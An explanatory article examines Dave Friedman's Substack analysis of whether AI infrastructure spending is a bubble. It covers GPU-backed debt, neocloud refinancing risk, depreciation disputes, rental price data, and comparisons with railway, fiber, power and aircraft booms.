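# Dave Friedman on whether AI investment is a bubble

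## Who Dave Friedman is and what he means by a bubble

Dave Friedman writes *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*, a Substack newsletter about how companies pay for the chips and data centers that run artificial intelligence. Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that big technology companies would spend about $3 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2028 and that their own cash flow would cover only half of it (Michigan Public, 2025). Much of the rest has to come from lenders. One of the main arguments about the AI economy is now whether these lenders and the companies' shareholders are funding a bubble.

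Friedman thinks many of the individual loans behind AI investment are well made, but that the companies taking them out depend on being able to borrow again and again. He also thinks nobody outside a few large firms can work out who has promised to pay whom if demand for AI weakens. This is a narrower claim than a yes or no on whether AI investment is a bubble.

The newsletter used to have a different subject, and Reletter's directory entry, *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*, still describes it as a report on "practical, real-world applications of AI". By mid-September 2026 the headlines on Friedman's home page (2026) were mostly about the debt behind AI chips and the price of renting them, though Friedman's *Sitemap* (2026) also lists pieces on Apple, the design company Figma and taxing AI to fund a basic income. Other writers on technology and finance read him. The novelist Robin Sloan recommended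 one of his posts in *The market for compute* (2025), and lesbarclays, in *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, names him as one of two writers who introduced the idea of AI chips as an asset class.

Friedman states no professional background in any of the posts named below, so readers can judge his case only by its figures and reasoning. In late May 2026, after some readers had messaged him about his use of AI, he opened *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* by stating that he makes "extensive use of AI tools" in both research and writing. Earlier that year he had built a financial model with Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic. He sometimes gives inconsistent figures. In one January 2026 post he writes that Meta lengthened the accounting life of its servers to 5.5 years, and in another from about the same time he describes the same change as going from 5 years to 6. His important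 figures are worth checking against the company filings behind them.

His financial interests are harder to judge. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, his July 2026 critique of a plan for slowing AI development, refers readers to a separate page of disclosures but does not itself name any holdings or clients. The newsletter's site also has a "Work with me" tab. His interests matter because he often argues that the industry needs a market in compute derivatives, contracts that let buyers and sellers of computing power fix a price in advance. Someone with a stake in such a market would gain if readers agreed. The posts don't show whether he has one.

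### How the money moves

The buyers of computing capacity are AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and hyperscalers. Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, that can pay for much of their own construction from profits. They also rent capacity from neoclouds, newer companies that buy GPUs largely with borrowed money and rent them out. GPUs are the processors that train and run most AI models. Developers put up the buildings and secure the power. Banks, investment funds and insurers lend money, and shareholders put in the rest and take the first losses.

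CoreWeave is the best-known neocloud. In *How CoreWeave Actually Finances Its GPUs*, Friedman (2025) found $20.7 billion of property and equipment in its quarterly accounts against $14.2 billion of debt, up from almost nothing before 2023. Customers had contracted to pay it about $50 billion. In his summary, CoreWeave buys GPUs "with other people's money" and leases the capacity to hyperscalers and labs.

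In a hypothetical deal, a neocloud wants to buy 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, from the Hopper generation, at $40,000 each, for a total of $400 million. It sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that holds only this project's chips, contract and debt, so that the project's lenders have first claim on the chips and contract. Shareholders put in $80 million. Lenders supply the other $320 million through a delayed draw term loan (DDTL), a loan agreed in advance that the SPV draws in stages as the chips arrive.

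A hyperscaler then signs a five-year take-or-pay contract, which obliges it to pay for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. It pays $2 per GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour). Ten thousand GPUs supply 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, so the contract brings in about $175 million a year. If power, space and staff cost $70 million of that, about $105 million is left for the lenders and shareholders.

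The interest rate on the loan is a benchmark plus a spread. If SOFR, the usual US benchmark, is 4 percent and the spread is 3 percentage points (300 basis points), the SPV pays 7 percent. The loan is amortizing, which means the SPV repays the principal in installments and owes nothing at the end. Loan payments come to about $78 million a year for five years. Shareholders keep the remaining $27 million or so a year, and when the contract ends they own the chips outright, whatever the chips are worth by then.

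These lenders care whether the customer pays and have little reason to care what a used H100 will fetch in five years. A customer with an investment-grade credit rating, which signals a low risk of default, therefore brings the spread down. Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026) puts CoreWeave's spread at 2.25 points on loans backed by a hyperscaler's contract and at 4.5 to 5.5 points on loans backed by weaker customers' contracts, for broadly the same hardware.

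The shareholders' profit after year five, by contrast, depends on the chips' economic life, which is how long a chip earns more than it costs to run. If the neocloud had also signed a fifteen-year lease on the building, it would have a duration mismatch, with commitments that outlast the assets meant to pay for them.

*The GPU Debt Treadmill* discusses loans of almost exactly this design, which Neil Tiwari of the investment firm Magnetar Capital had described on a podcast. Friedman calls them "well-designed infrastructure credit" and says the pitch would satisfy him if he were investing.

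Many deals add a guarantor. The neocloud FluidStack rents space from TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner, under two ten-year agreements, and Google has promised to cover part of the payments if FluidStack misses them. Friedman explains in *FluidStack and the GPU Financing Problem* that Google gets an option on the power and the data center capacity in return. The Australian bank Macquarie is lending up to $10 billion with GPUs as the nominal collateral, but Friedman thinks it is really relying on Google's balance sheet. The research firm SemiAnalysis observes that most lending follows a template of five-year deals with this kind of guarantee, which leaves shorter rentals scarce.

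### Three things "bubble" can mean

In December 2025 Alex Davis, an investor whose firm had just backed a deal between Nvidia and the chip company Groq, warned of a data center bust and "a significant financial crisis". *An AI super-bull who just backed the Nvidia-Groq deal* (Roytburg, 2025) presented this as a surprise. His warning is less surprising once we distinguish the meanings of "bubble", which we can do using the invented deal.

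A bubble may mean share prices that future profits will not justify. Suppose investors value the shareholders' stake in that SPV at $1 billion because they expect the neocloud to repeat the deal many times at higher rents. If it never does, the stake could lose most of its market value even though every GPU has a paying customer for five years and the lenders are repaid in full.

The word may instead refer to overbuild, which means building capacity that customers won't pay enough to use. Suppose a hyperscaler buys the same 10,000 GPUs with its own cash, then finds no work for them that covers the electricity bill. It has wasted $400 million, but no lender loses money, and shareholders who had allowed for some waste have no reason to sell.

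"Bubble" may also mean debt that cannot survive a setback. In a variant of the original deal, the $320 million is due in a single payment after two years, and the neocloud is counting on a new loan to make that payment. If lenders stop lending in the month it is due, the SPV defaults even though the chips are busy and the shares are sensibly priced.

AI could be useful, even transformative, in all three cases. The newsletter Fintech Brain Food makes this point about debt: "An asset can be real and its financing can still go insane."

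One kind of trouble can bring on another, and commentators often treat the sequence as automatic. The analyst Gil Luria told Michigan Public that if the AI market merely settled into steady growth, there would soon be too much capacity and "the debt will be worthless". That does not follow for the deal above, because the hyperscaler owes its payments even if the GPUs sit idle. Excess capacity would lead to the losses Luria describes only if customers could not pay or their contracts ended before the loans did. Both situations exist, but the total amount of building doesn't show how common they are. That depends on the particular contracts.

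Friedman writes mostly about the debt, and treats overbuilding as something that might set off a crisis. His worry about FluidStack's financing, for example, is that a fall in AI demand would hit every neocloud at once, lenders would call on all the guarantees from Google, Microsoft and Amazon together, and nobody outside those companies knows how large the guarantees are. He doesn't doubt that Google could pay or that the demand for computing is real today.

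Wing VC counts a little over $20 billion in announced loans backed by GPUs, while Morgan Stanley estimates that outside money will need to fund about $1.5 trillion of AI building by the end of 2028. The two figures cover different periods and are only roughly comparable. Even so, trouble confined to GPU-backed loans would be small compared with the whole buildout. Friedman's argument has wide consequences only if the trouble spreads to larger companies through the guarantees or the neoclouds' customers.

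### Friedman's position from July 2025 to September 2026

In *The coming GPU futures market* (July 2025), Friedman was concerned with scarcity. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for a better financial market for computing power, and he explained who might use one: labs afraid of shortages and price spikes, cloud companies that wanted steadier costs, and traders who wanted to profit from price swings. He compared GPU time to oil, which airlines buy in advance at a fixed price.

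On November 1, 2025, Friedman used the word "bubble" in an argument about how companies account for chips. Companies spread the cost of a chip over several years, a practice called depreciation, and he argued that hyperscalers were spreading it over more years than the chips would last. He said this makes profits look smoother than the business really is, so investors underestimate the risk and put in too much money, which he called "the essence of the bubble dynamic". This is his most direct writing on the question. It explains how a bubble would form, but not how far this one has gone or when it might end.

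The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, made a similar charge that month. He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Friedman (2026) replied on January 19 in *The $176 Billion Accounting Question at the Heart of the AI Boom*, and came as close as he has to a verdict. He asked whether the buildout was sustainable or "a capex bubble dressed up in accounting" (capex is capital expenditure, spending on long-lived equipment), and answered that the truth was "probably somewhere in between". He then turned to the narrower question of depreciation, writing that GPUs probably last longer than the pessimists think but less long than the accounts assume, and that the companies are probably optimistic, not fraudulent. Those claims don't settle whether the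 buildout will pay for itself.

That post also contains his most direct discussion of share prices. His model shows one company in the third year of a GPU investment under two depreciation schedules. With fast depreciation it earns $1.79 a share and trades at 56 times earnings. With slow depreciation it earns $4.68 and trades at 21 times, although the cash coming in is the same. The choice of schedule is harmless if investors look past reported earnings to the cash, but slower depreciation inflates the share price if they buy on reported earnings. Friedman says there is evidence for both views, but both of his examples suggest that investors were looking at the cash, which weakens the November mechanism. Amazon's shares did not collapse when it shortened its schedule, and Meta's did not soar when it lengthened its own.

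From late January, Friedman wrote mainly about debt. In *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset*, he treated the short life of the chips as the lenders' central problem, since the collateral might be obsolete before the loans matured. He also pointed out that Nvidia invests in neoclouds that then borrow against Nvidia chips to buy more of them. If older chips no longer had customers, he warned, "the circularity becomes a spiral". Within weeks, in the FluidStack post, he argued that lenders were relying on the guarantor and hardly at all on the chips. By the time of *The GPU Debt Treadmill*, he accepted that depreciation does not matter to a lender if a strong customer pays off the loan in full. He now placed the danger with the neocloud itself, which must keep raising money for each new generation of chips.

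Friedman's May 2026 post on CoreWeave completed that shift by arguing that the loan depends on the customer's ability to pay, and that the GPUs are what lenders fall back on if the customer can't. He listed four developments that would prove this reading wrong, which makes it easier to test than most writing on the AI bubble. But the claim is about how lenders price loans, and it could hold in a boom or a bust. His August headline, "The Market is Pricing Payment Certainty, Not GPUs", continued the theme, and the subtitle mentioned stress in GPU-backed debt.

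Friedman never presents any of this as a change of mind. In the free text of his posts from July 2025 to May 2026, he also doesn't give a probability that AI investment is a bubble or a date by which it might burst.

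## Short-lived chips and the need to keep borrowing

Friedman's argument begins with how long each part of an AI data center lasts. In his note of November 1, 2025, he wrote that AI models turn over in about 18 months and that GPUs lose their value in about three years, although hyperscalers depreciate them over about five. The building lasts 15 to 30 years. A company that borrows for 20 years to build one is therefore counting on six or seven generations of chips, most of which nobody has designed yet.

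He named three consequences. Valuations become distorted because GPU spending and the jump in revenue come early, while depreciation comes late. Capital becomes hard to reuse because a 2025 cluster of H100s won't easily take 2027 chips, which will need different networking and power. Smoothed earnings also encourage the over-investment that he called the essence of a bubble.

The point about timing holds even if chips last much longer than three years. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) considers an H100 that cost $40,000 in the second half of 2023, including its share of the server and network. At the rents of the time, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, and Zeoli expects it to earn about $12,000 a year in years four to six. Spreading the cost evenly over six years gives a charge of $6,667 a year, which is 21 percent of the chip's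 cash earnings in year one and 56 percent in year six. While a company is growing fast, most of its chips are new, so its margins look good. Zeoli estimates that growth adds about ten percentage points to the margin and that this gain disappears when growth stops.

### The dispute over depreciation

According to Friedman, Michael Burry complains that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle spread the cost of their GPUs over five to six years, when he thinks the chips' real economic life is two or three. Friedman correctly credits Burry with the $176 billion estimate.

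Friedman also tried to reproduce Burry's total. He calculated that for more than $600 billion of GPUs bought over the next few years, a three-year schedule would add $50 billion to $60 billion a year to depreciation compared with a six-year one. Over three years, that comes close to Burry's total. The annual figure holds only if the chips enter service gradually. In Friedman's smaller example, $10 billion of GPUs makes a difference of $1.8 billion a year, which would mean $108 billion a year for $600 billion of chips already in service. Because Friedman assumes a three-year life, his agreement with Burry is not evidence that three years is right.

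His main evidence that managers have a lot of freedom in choosing a server's useful life is that Amazon and Meta changed it in opposite directions in early 2025. Amazon cut the life of some servers from six years to five, and Friedman puts the cost at $700 million of operating income plus $920 million of accelerated depreciation. Amazon's annual report for 2025, quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, confirms the change and gives the pace of AI development as a reason. But the report, which was published after Friedman wrote, puts the extra depreciation for the year at $1.4 billion, twice his $700 million figure.

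Meta (2025) raised the assumed useful life of certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years and expected this to lower its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The final reduction was $2.92 billion, according to the annual report quoted by Hudson Labs. Friedman has given both 5.5 and 6 years for Meta, and the correct figure is 5.5.

Friedman overstates the contrast between Amazon and Meta. He writes "Same GPUs. Same Nvidia chips," but both companies were describing servers and networking equipment in general, and Amazon's change covered only part of its fleet. Their estimates of useful life also moved closer together, as Amazon cut its estimate for that part to five years and Meta raised its own from five to five and a half.

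Friedman's larger concern is a sudden write-down. Suppose a company's accounts value its GPUs at $7 billion, but the market would pay only $3 billion. If the company can't expect to recover the $7 billion, it has to take the $4 billion loss at once. At a company like CoreWeave, which pledges GPUs as collateral, such a loss might also breach covenants, the conditions a borrower agrees to keep, and so turn an accounting problem into a debt problem. That would require a steep fall in what older chips can earn.

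### A safe loan to a fragile company

Tiwari of Magnetar Capital argued in No Priors' *How Capital is Powering the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), a podcast interview released on February 26, that lenders have little to fear from depreciation. Magnetar, which manages about $22 billion, first invested in CoreWeave in 2021, so he is defending his own firm's business.

Press coverage had compared these loans to borrowing against a used car. Tiwari replied that the GPUs are only the second or third line of collateral. The lender relies first on the customer's take-or-pay contract, and the neocloud repays the whole loan from that income. The equipment typically pays back its cost in two to three years, while the loan runs for four or five. Once the loan is repaid, the neocloud can rent out the chips again and keep the proceeds.

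About a week later, in early March 2026, Friedman accepted in *The GPU Debt Treadmill* that this reasoning holds for the individual loan, but he argued that the company doing the borrowing is still at risk. By the third year of the contract, the neocloud's H100s are competing with chips that are at least ten times as efficient for the most profitable work. To keep up, the company has to raise money for the new generation, then for the one after that. He expects any failure to come "at the corporate level", because each SPV can pay its lenders on schedule while the company that runs them all struggles to raise the next round of money.

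Friedman lists three assumptions underneath the whole system:

- Demand for computing power stays insatiable.
- Each generation of chips earns its returns before the next makes it obsolete.
- Shareholders keep supporting the neoclouds through one generation after another.

He doesn't predict that any of them will fail. The first matters most, because as long as customers want every chip they can get, old chips keep earning money and shareholders have a reason to stay invested.

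He says less about how the company's trouble would affect the SPV's lenders. He mentions the company's staff, customer support and other obligations, and writes that corporate stress could affect its ability to manage existing debts. That is plausible, since an SPV needs someone to run its chips. Lenders already charge more interest on these loans than the customer itself would pay to borrow, which Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, attribute to doubt about whether the neocloud can deliver.

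Friedman's reply also doesn't address a change that Tiwari described in the same interview. Every customer in the early loans had an investment-grade rating, but the customers in newer loans include AI labs and startups as well as hyperscalers. A startup that runs out of money can't honor a take-or-pay contract, however carefully the lender has arranged the repayments, so Friedman may have conceded too much about the safety of the newer loans. The change was still limited in July, when Nishball and colleagues found that lenders still required a contract or guarantee from an investment-grade company.

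### The treadmill in numbers

The hypothetical deal from the first section, whose figures are invented and not Friedman's, shows how a neocloud could repay its loan and still get stuck. The deal leaves about $27 million a year after running costs and loan payments. After five years the neocloud owes nothing and has saved about $135 million, assuming it has paid no dividends and has no other costs.

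The neocloud now wants 10,000 new GPUs, again for $400 million, but rents have fallen and the best contract on offer pays $1.50 an hour instead of $2. That leaves about $61 million a year after running costs. Lenders commonly want this cash to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments, according to Nishball and colleagues. The neocloud can afford payments of about $47 million a year, enough for a five-year loan of about $194 million at 7 percent. It has to find the other $206 million itself and is $71 million short. The old chips, rented at $1 an hour, bring in only about $18 million a year after costs.

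The first lenders have lost nothing, but shareholders have to decide whether to put in $71 million just after rents have dropped by a quarter. If they refuse, the neocloud is left with an aging fleet and perhaps a building lease with ten years to run.

The problem disappears if the new contract is at $2.50 an hour, because the neocloud could then borrow 80 percent of the price, as before, and pay the rest from savings. The problem also disappears if the first deal was as profitable as the ones Tiwari describes. A cluster that pays back its cost in two and a half years earns $160 million a year, which would leave the neocloud with about $410 million after repaying the loan, enough to buy the next generation with cash. Much of the invented deal's fragility comes from its payback time of almost four years.

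A neocloud could also stop buying chips, collect rent on the ones it has until its contracts run out, and then close. Shareholders who had paid for growth would lose heavily, but the SPVs' lenders would not. Creditors are at greater risk when the company has long leases or unsecured bonds, as CoreWeave does, because it has to pay those from whatever is left after the SPVs have paid their own lenders.

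### Nvidia as supplier, investor and guarantor

The hypothetical deal also helps explain Friedman's worry about Nvidia's investments in neoclouds that borrow against its chips. If Nvidia had supplied the $80 million of shareholders' money, lenders would have added $320 million, and most of the $400 million would have been spent on hardware built around Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's investment would have produced several times as much in sales, and anyone who used those sales to measure demand would have counted some of Nvidia's own money as demand.

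If customers then stopped using older chips, the collateral would be worth less and lenders would offer less against it. Neoclouds would order fewer chips, so Nvidia would lose sales. Its shareholdings would also fall in value just as the neoclouds needed an investor.

On the No Priors podcast, Tiwari answered that circular financing is a problem when it pays for capacity that has no customers, and that he could find no idle GPUs. He put the market for AI in business at about $37 billion the year before, and the hyperscalers' expected capital spending in 2026 at $660 billion to $690 billion. The first number leaves out consumers and comes from an earlier year, but the gap is very large. Busy chips show that customers want computing power at today's prices, but those customers may not earn enough to keep paying for it, and some of them pay with investors' money.

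Nvidia has since taken on more of the risk. Nishball and colleagues describe a program in which Nvidia guarantees a neocloud a minimum rent, typically for six years. In their example, Nvidia guarantees $3.68 an hour in the first year on chips that rent for $6.75, and takes 40 percent of the difference. Lenders can then rely on Nvidia's credit rating, so the neocloud can rent to startups that want short contracts and have no credit rating.

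Nobody involved intends to use the guarantee. If a neocloud had to use it, Nishball and colleagues calculate that the neocloud could still cover its debt payments but would earn a return of about zero or slightly less. That would leave it almost nothing to put towards its next chips, which is the situation Friedman describes. Many neoclouds would probably call on Nvidia at the same time, because they would all face the same low rents. Nvidia's chip sales would probably be falling then too.

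### Whether old chips stop earning

Friedman's assumption about obsolescence is the easiest of the three to test. Tiwari had said that Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, might be 90 to 100 times as efficient as Hopper at inference (running a trained model to answer requests). Friedman builds on that figure in the main text of *The GPU Debt Treadmill*, but he explains in a footnote that it compares a full rack of the newest chips, running fully optimized software, with H100s. He puts the gain per GPU at 15 to 30 times, depending on the work. He argues that this is still enough to make the older chips uneconomic for the most valuable work within two or three years.

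The rents he cites seemed to support him. In January he wrote that an H100 had cost more than $8 an hour in 2023 and only $1 to $2 at auction by late 2024, and he has also cited a 44 percent fall in H100 rents. But in April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that prices for one-year H100 contracts had risen by almost 40 percent in five months. Some customers were renewing at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for a small cluster had none left.

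EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest figures. On November 28, the implied rental price was $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $6.88 for an H200, a later Hopper chip. The B200 and B300, two Blackwell models, were $9.52 and $10.85. Prices vary with the measure used. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53, well above the $2.74 customers were paying.

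| Date | H100 rent per GPU-hour | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8.00 | Rental price | Zeoli |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot | Zeoli |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot | Zeoli |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| September 14, 2026 | $2.75 | Spot | Zeoli |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions | EconoTimes |
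| November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | Implied | EconoTimes |

An H100 therefore rents for nearly two-thirds less than in 2023 but clearly more than a year ago. Zeoli puts the rent of the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, against a cash running cost of about $0.40, and reports that CoreWeave signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that runs to 2029. The chips also rarely wear out. At one research cluster, operators replaced fewer than 1 percent of their A100s and H100s a year.

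In *Charts of the Week*, Sternstein (2026) found in October that every GPU model in one price series cost more to rent than in January. Rents were 9 to 143 percent above the line for a steady six-year decline. Sternstein, who was writing for the venture capital firm a16z, acknowledges that A100 and H100 rents had spent more time below that line than above it. Several months of high rents don't establish what a chip will earn over six years.

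A reader who commented on Friedman's *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset* pointed out that much of the confusion comes from the word "obsolete", which can mean that much better chips exist or that the old ones no longer earn enough to be worth running. Blackwell chips might be obsolete in the first sense within 2026 but useful until 2032 or later. The reader still expected some lenders to take heavy losses one day, though not in 2026 or 2027.

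Resale prices are a poor guide to the second kind of obsolescence, because many owners can't freely sell. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, points out that credit agreements at CoreWeave and two other neoclouds forbid routine sales of GPU servers. The important figure is the rent a chip commands when its first contract ends, which depends on a few large customers. Microsoft supplied 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and CoreWeave's annual report also lists it as a competitor.

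Some evidence does favor Friedman. In April, Tunguz (2026) took the widening gap between B200 and H200 rental prices as a sign that older chips lose value when new models need new hardware. The gap was about $1.80 in April and $2.64 in late November, although both prices had risen.

The November prices also allow a rough test of his footnote. Customers were paying $2.95 an hour for an H100. If a B300 does 15 times as much inference, a customer choosing purely on cost should pay one-fifteenth as much for the H100 as for the B300, or about $0.72 an hour. If it does 30 times as much, the H100 price should be $0.36, which is less than the roughly $0.40 an hour it costs to run one.

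Part of the explanation is that some work gains less from the new chips. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still offer the best value for training models. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that models anyone can download and run also keep older GPUs in use. Scarcity must also account for some of it. SemiAnalysis found in April that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and that expensive memory had led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters.

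Friedman's three-year lifespan therefore looks too short, and neoclouds need to borrow to replace their chips less often than he suggested in March. If a neocloud's old chips still earn money after it has repaid the loan, it can spend that money on new ones. For now, neoclouds borrow mainly to expand, and slowing expansion is easier than replacing a worthless fleet. But if the high rents come largely from a shortage, they will last only as long as demand stays ahead of construction. If supply catches up, rents on old chips could drop towards the levels that Friedman's efficiency figures imply, and neoclouds would lose that income just as lenders became more cautious about financing the next generation of chips.

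## Comparisons with railways, fiber networks, power plants and aircraft

Lenders financed expensive equipment with uncertain demand many times before AI. Friedman uses power plants and aircraft to explain how loans to neoclouds work, and the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s as a warning.

In December 2025 Friedman wrote that CoreWeave's accounts looked like those of "a 1990s independent power producer". Such producers built power stations largely with borrowed money and often sold the electricity to a utility under a long contract. CoreWeave's property and equipment included $14.6 billion of technology such as GPUs, servers and networking gear. It also had $5.3 billion of deferred revenue, which is money customers had paid for computing it had yet to deliver. Friedman thinks these prepayments behave like short-term loans. He wants readers to see CoreWeave as debt-funded infrastructure rather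 than a cloud software company.

Friedman thinks CoreWeave resembles a power producer except in the markets available to it. A power producer can use derivatives to fix the price of its electricity in advance, but CoreWeave has no such market for computing power. Friedman proposes creating one.

In the free part of the post, Friedman's comparison stops in the 1990s, but later events that he does not discuss there bear on his remedy. Around 2000, many producers built gas-fired plants without long contracts, expecting to sell the power at market prices. Enron, a leading trader of power derivatives, collapsed in December 2001. New plants pushed prices down and lenders pulled back. NRG Energy and Mirant filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005. Power derivatives already existed but did not prevent these bankruptcies. Producers that had sold their output in advance to creditworthy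 customers were much safer, which fits Friedman's later view that the customer's ability to pay matters most.

Most of the plants kept running, and AI companies now seek out power producers as partners. *The Moat Is Not the Model, It's the Megawatt* (2026), an industry newsletter, described AI builders buying power producers or forming joint ventures with them. In one June deal, the investment firm KKR launched a data infrastructure company with Nvidia and Vistra, a power producer with about 50 gigawatts of capacity.

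Friedman compares GPUs with aircraft as collateral. If an airline stops paying, the lender can repossess a Boeing 737 and lease it to another airline, because the plane earns money for 20 to 30 years. He made the comparison in early 2026, when he still saw GPUs' short life as the lenders' main problem. He also likened Nvidia's role to that of Boeing Capital, the finance arm through which Boeing helps customers pay for its planes. He could have made more of the fact that a manufacturer can repossess a plane it lends against, while Nvidia, as a shareholder in neoclouds, is paid only after their lenders.

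### The fiber boom

On January 19, 2026, Friedman wrote that the telecom comparison "cuts both ways". The fiber boom also had aggressive depreciation, circular financing and confidence that demand would justify the construction. When it ended, companies went bankrupt, and new owners bought their fiber for very little and used it profitably for decades. Friedman doubted that AI would have "the same soft landing", because a buyer of cheap three-year-old GPUs would have to compete with companies running current ones, and he concluded that old chips become e-waste.

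Friedman gives no figures for the fiber boom, and other estimates depend on what they count. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) puts spending on fiber at more than $100 billion. *Dark Fiber, Again*, by divergentcompute, puts telecom investment from 1996 to 2001 at more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed and spent before any buyers had signed contracts.

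Equipment makers engaged in circular financing by lending carriers the money to buy their products. Tunguz puts the commitments at $8.1 billion for Lucent, $3.1 billion for Nortel and $2.4 billion for Cisco. Lucent's bad-debt rate then rose from 2.6 percent to 60 percent in a year, according to divergentcompute. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in 2002 with $25.5 billion in assets. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* counts more than 60 telecom failures between 2001 and 2003.

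Customers did come, but too late for the original owners. E-commerce grew from about 1 percent of US retail sales in 2000 to about 16 percent today, according to LPI's *We Will Need All Those Data Centers (Part 1)*. Global Crossing's fiber is still in use, according to Pracap's *Global Crossing Is Reborn*. Some other fiber from those years probably never carried any traffic, because better fiber became available. Carriers had often laid several conduits and filled only one, so in at least some places they could pull the new fiber through the empty ones.

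In *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?*, the economics journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argues that AI differs from the fiber boom on the most important point. He writes that more than 95 percent of the fiber in the ground was unused by the early 2000s, whereas the cost of renting an H100 has risen by more than half since December 2025. He also compares share prices. Some dot-com companies traded at several hundred times their earnings, while Nvidia traded at less than 13 times in mid-November 2026. The share-price comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia's earnings come from the spending in dispute and would shrink with it. Thompson also thinks the case for a bubble is not hard to make.

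Some AI capacity is idle. During 2026 Meta announced that it would offer outside customers much of the data center capacity its own models weren't using. divergentcompute sees a hyperscaler renting out "excess AI compute" as the direct successor to dark fiber, meaning fiber that carries no traffic. Stonepeak's *The Adolescence of AI* concludes instead that the industry is growing more disciplined, which is good news for lenders. That conclusion suits Stonepeak, which invests in infrastructure, but rents support it for now. A company that can rent out its surplus in a rising market has misjudged its own needs, but that is a much smaller mistake than laying cable that nobody wants.

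### The railways

The arguments here comparing AI with the railway booms come from other writers. Friedman doesn't make that comparison in any of the posts discussed above.

According to the anonymous blog *just a tourist*, Britain had about 2,000 miles of track in 1845, and Parliament authorized another 8,000 over the next two years. The blog adds that about a third of the new companies had collapsed or never built their lines by 1850, and that share prices fell by 66 percent. The boom cost around £200 million, roughly 40 percent of Britain's annual output, though investors paid it over several years. Much of the network stayed in use.

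The American railroad boom ended in 1873, when Jay Cooke & Company, the bank behind the Northern Pacific Railroad, failed and set off a panic, a wave of railroad bankruptcies and a depression that lasted for years. Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business* recounts that the Northern Pacific went bankrupt more than once but finished its line, which is now part of BNSF Railway.

The AI buildout is now large enough for these comparisons to be reasonable. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that four of the biggest US technology companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, most of it on data centers and chips. That is a little over 2 percent of US output. In March, *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) put the big four's 2026 total at $610 billion to $665 billion, already about 70 percent above 2025.

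Estimates differ on how AI spending compares with spending on the railroads. Liaquat Ahamed, a historian of financial crises, describes the 1870s as the last time private investment in a new kind of infrastructure reached 2 to 3 percent of GDP. In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, Ahamed (2026) finds the resemblance terrifying. But in July 2025 the investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), estimated that AI spending's share of GDP was only about 20 percent of the railroads' peak share. If he was right, growth since then has brought it to between a third and two-fifths of that peak. The two men are probably measuring different things, and neither figure shows whether the spending will pay off.

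| Case | Asset life | Source of funds | Was demand contracted? | Did capacity stand idle? | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Many decades | Shareholders and bondholders | Mostly not | Many planned lines were never built | Much of the track and the routes |
| Fiber | Decades | Mostly debt, some from suppliers | Mostly not | Over 95 percent in the early 2000s | Fiber and conduits |
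| Independent power producers | About 30 years or more | Mostly debt | Often in the 1990s, less so around 2000 | Many new gas plants ran well below capacity | Most of the plants |
| Aircraft | 20 to 30 years | Airlines, banks, leasing companies and manufacturers | Usually, through leases of several years | In slumps, when airlines park planes | Planes, which move to other airlines |
| AI data centers | About six years for chips, 15 to 30 for buildings | Hyperscalers' profits, shareholders and growing debt | Mostly for neoclouds; hyperscalers also build for themselves | Some, including Meta's surplus | Not yet known |

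AI looks worse than the others in the first column, but in the third the neoclouds look better than the railways or the fiber companies. The aircraft row describes an industry that goes through slumps rather than a single boom and bust.

### Whether the margin for error is thinner

Friedman makes his biggest historical claim at the end of *The GPU Debt Treadmill*. He writes that "the margin for error is thinner than in any prior infrastructure buildout" because each generation of chips improves on the last by multiples rather than percentages. He doesn't go through the earlier buildouts to show this.

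A hypothetical example shows where he is right. Suppose a fiber cable and a set of chips cost $100 million each. The cable lasts 30 years and the chips last six. If customers arrived at once, each investment would earn a steady income that gave investors a return of 8 percent a year. If customers arrive three years late, the remaining income is worth $77 million at the start for the cable and $44 million for the chips. The real loss on the chips would probably be larger, because a GPU earns most when it is new.

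If the customers arrive on time but pay 20 percent less than expected, both projects lose 20 percent of their expected revenue. A short life therefore makes mistakes about timing much more damaging without changing the effect of mistakes about price.

Sterling reports that some AI companies already have hardware sitting in warehouses because they lack the electricity to run it. Six months in storage uses up a twelfth of the hardware's six-year life, probably the part when it would have earned the most. Fiber-optic cable loses almost nothing if it sits unused in the ground for six months.

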